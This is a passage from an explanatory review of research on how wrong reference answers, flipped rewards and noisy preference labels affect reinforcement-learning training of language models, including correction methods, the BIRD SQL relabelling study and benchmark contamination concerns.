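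Smaller amounts of noise did less harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong. Using random numbers as references did more harm than using the model's own mistakes, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The model would rarely match a random number, so $J$ is close to 0 for these questions and the theory predicts no progress rather than a decline.

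Zhu and Kang then tried five modified training methods with half of the references wrong. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, using the true error rates. No method beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

The same happened with human mistakes. The BIRD dataset contains questions about databases, each with a reference query in the database language SQL. Zhu and Kang took 600 training questions at random. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 of the 600 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters then trained on either the original or the corrected version. On a test set with corrected references, training on the original version gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Forward correction didn't help consistently, and it scored 5.1 to 16.3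 points below training on the corrected data.

Replacing the wrong references was therefore much more effective than adjusting the updates. It also took a lot of work, since at least two people had to examine each question.

### Why other studies found training robust

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, 2025) reached a far more optimistic conclusion about noisy rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter model in the study rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards.

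This doesn't contradict Zhu and Kang, because flipped rewards and wrong references affect training differently. When the reward for a question flips, every wrong answer to it earns a reward. The only general behavior this could reinforce is answering wrongly, which the rewards on the other 60% of questions discourage. A wrong reference rewards one specific answer, which the model may already be inclined to produce, and the other questions may not contradict it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes a related distinction. A wrong reference can influence training only if the model sometimes produces a matching answer.

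Robustness to flipped rewards also has limits. Gupta and Joshi report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, flipping whole groups of rewards at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Some of the apparent robustness may come from the choice of model and benchmark. Training one Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, against 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that many of them were in its training data. An improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model learned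 anything from the rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Preferences between answers

When developers train on human preferences, a reward model learns a score for each answer from annotators' choices between pairs. If the first answer's score is higher by $s$, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the choices at random, forward correction instead uses

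$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Forward and backward correction both work here as they do for class labels with uniform flips. They change which scores fit the data best as well as the size of the steps, whereas correcting verifier rewards changes only the step size.

Real labelling errors are probably more common when the two answers are close in quality, which a constant $\varepsilon$ ignores. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based training in which a leading noise-robust method performed much worse in some settings when the errors depended on features of the behaviour being compared. A method without any explicit noise correction often did better there.

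Disagreement between annotators differs from flips, because a flip is a mistake that reverses an annotator's real preference, whereas someone in the minority may have chosen exactly what they wanted. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a short answer, 30% prefer a detailed one, and nobody makes a mistake. The score difference that fits these choices is 0.85. Correcting for an assumed 20% flips would raise the estimated share who prefer the short answer to 83% and the score difference to 1.61. Assuming 30% flips would raise the estimated share to 100%. Asking each annotator twice can help to distinguish mistakes from firm preferences, just as it helps to identify undecided annotators.
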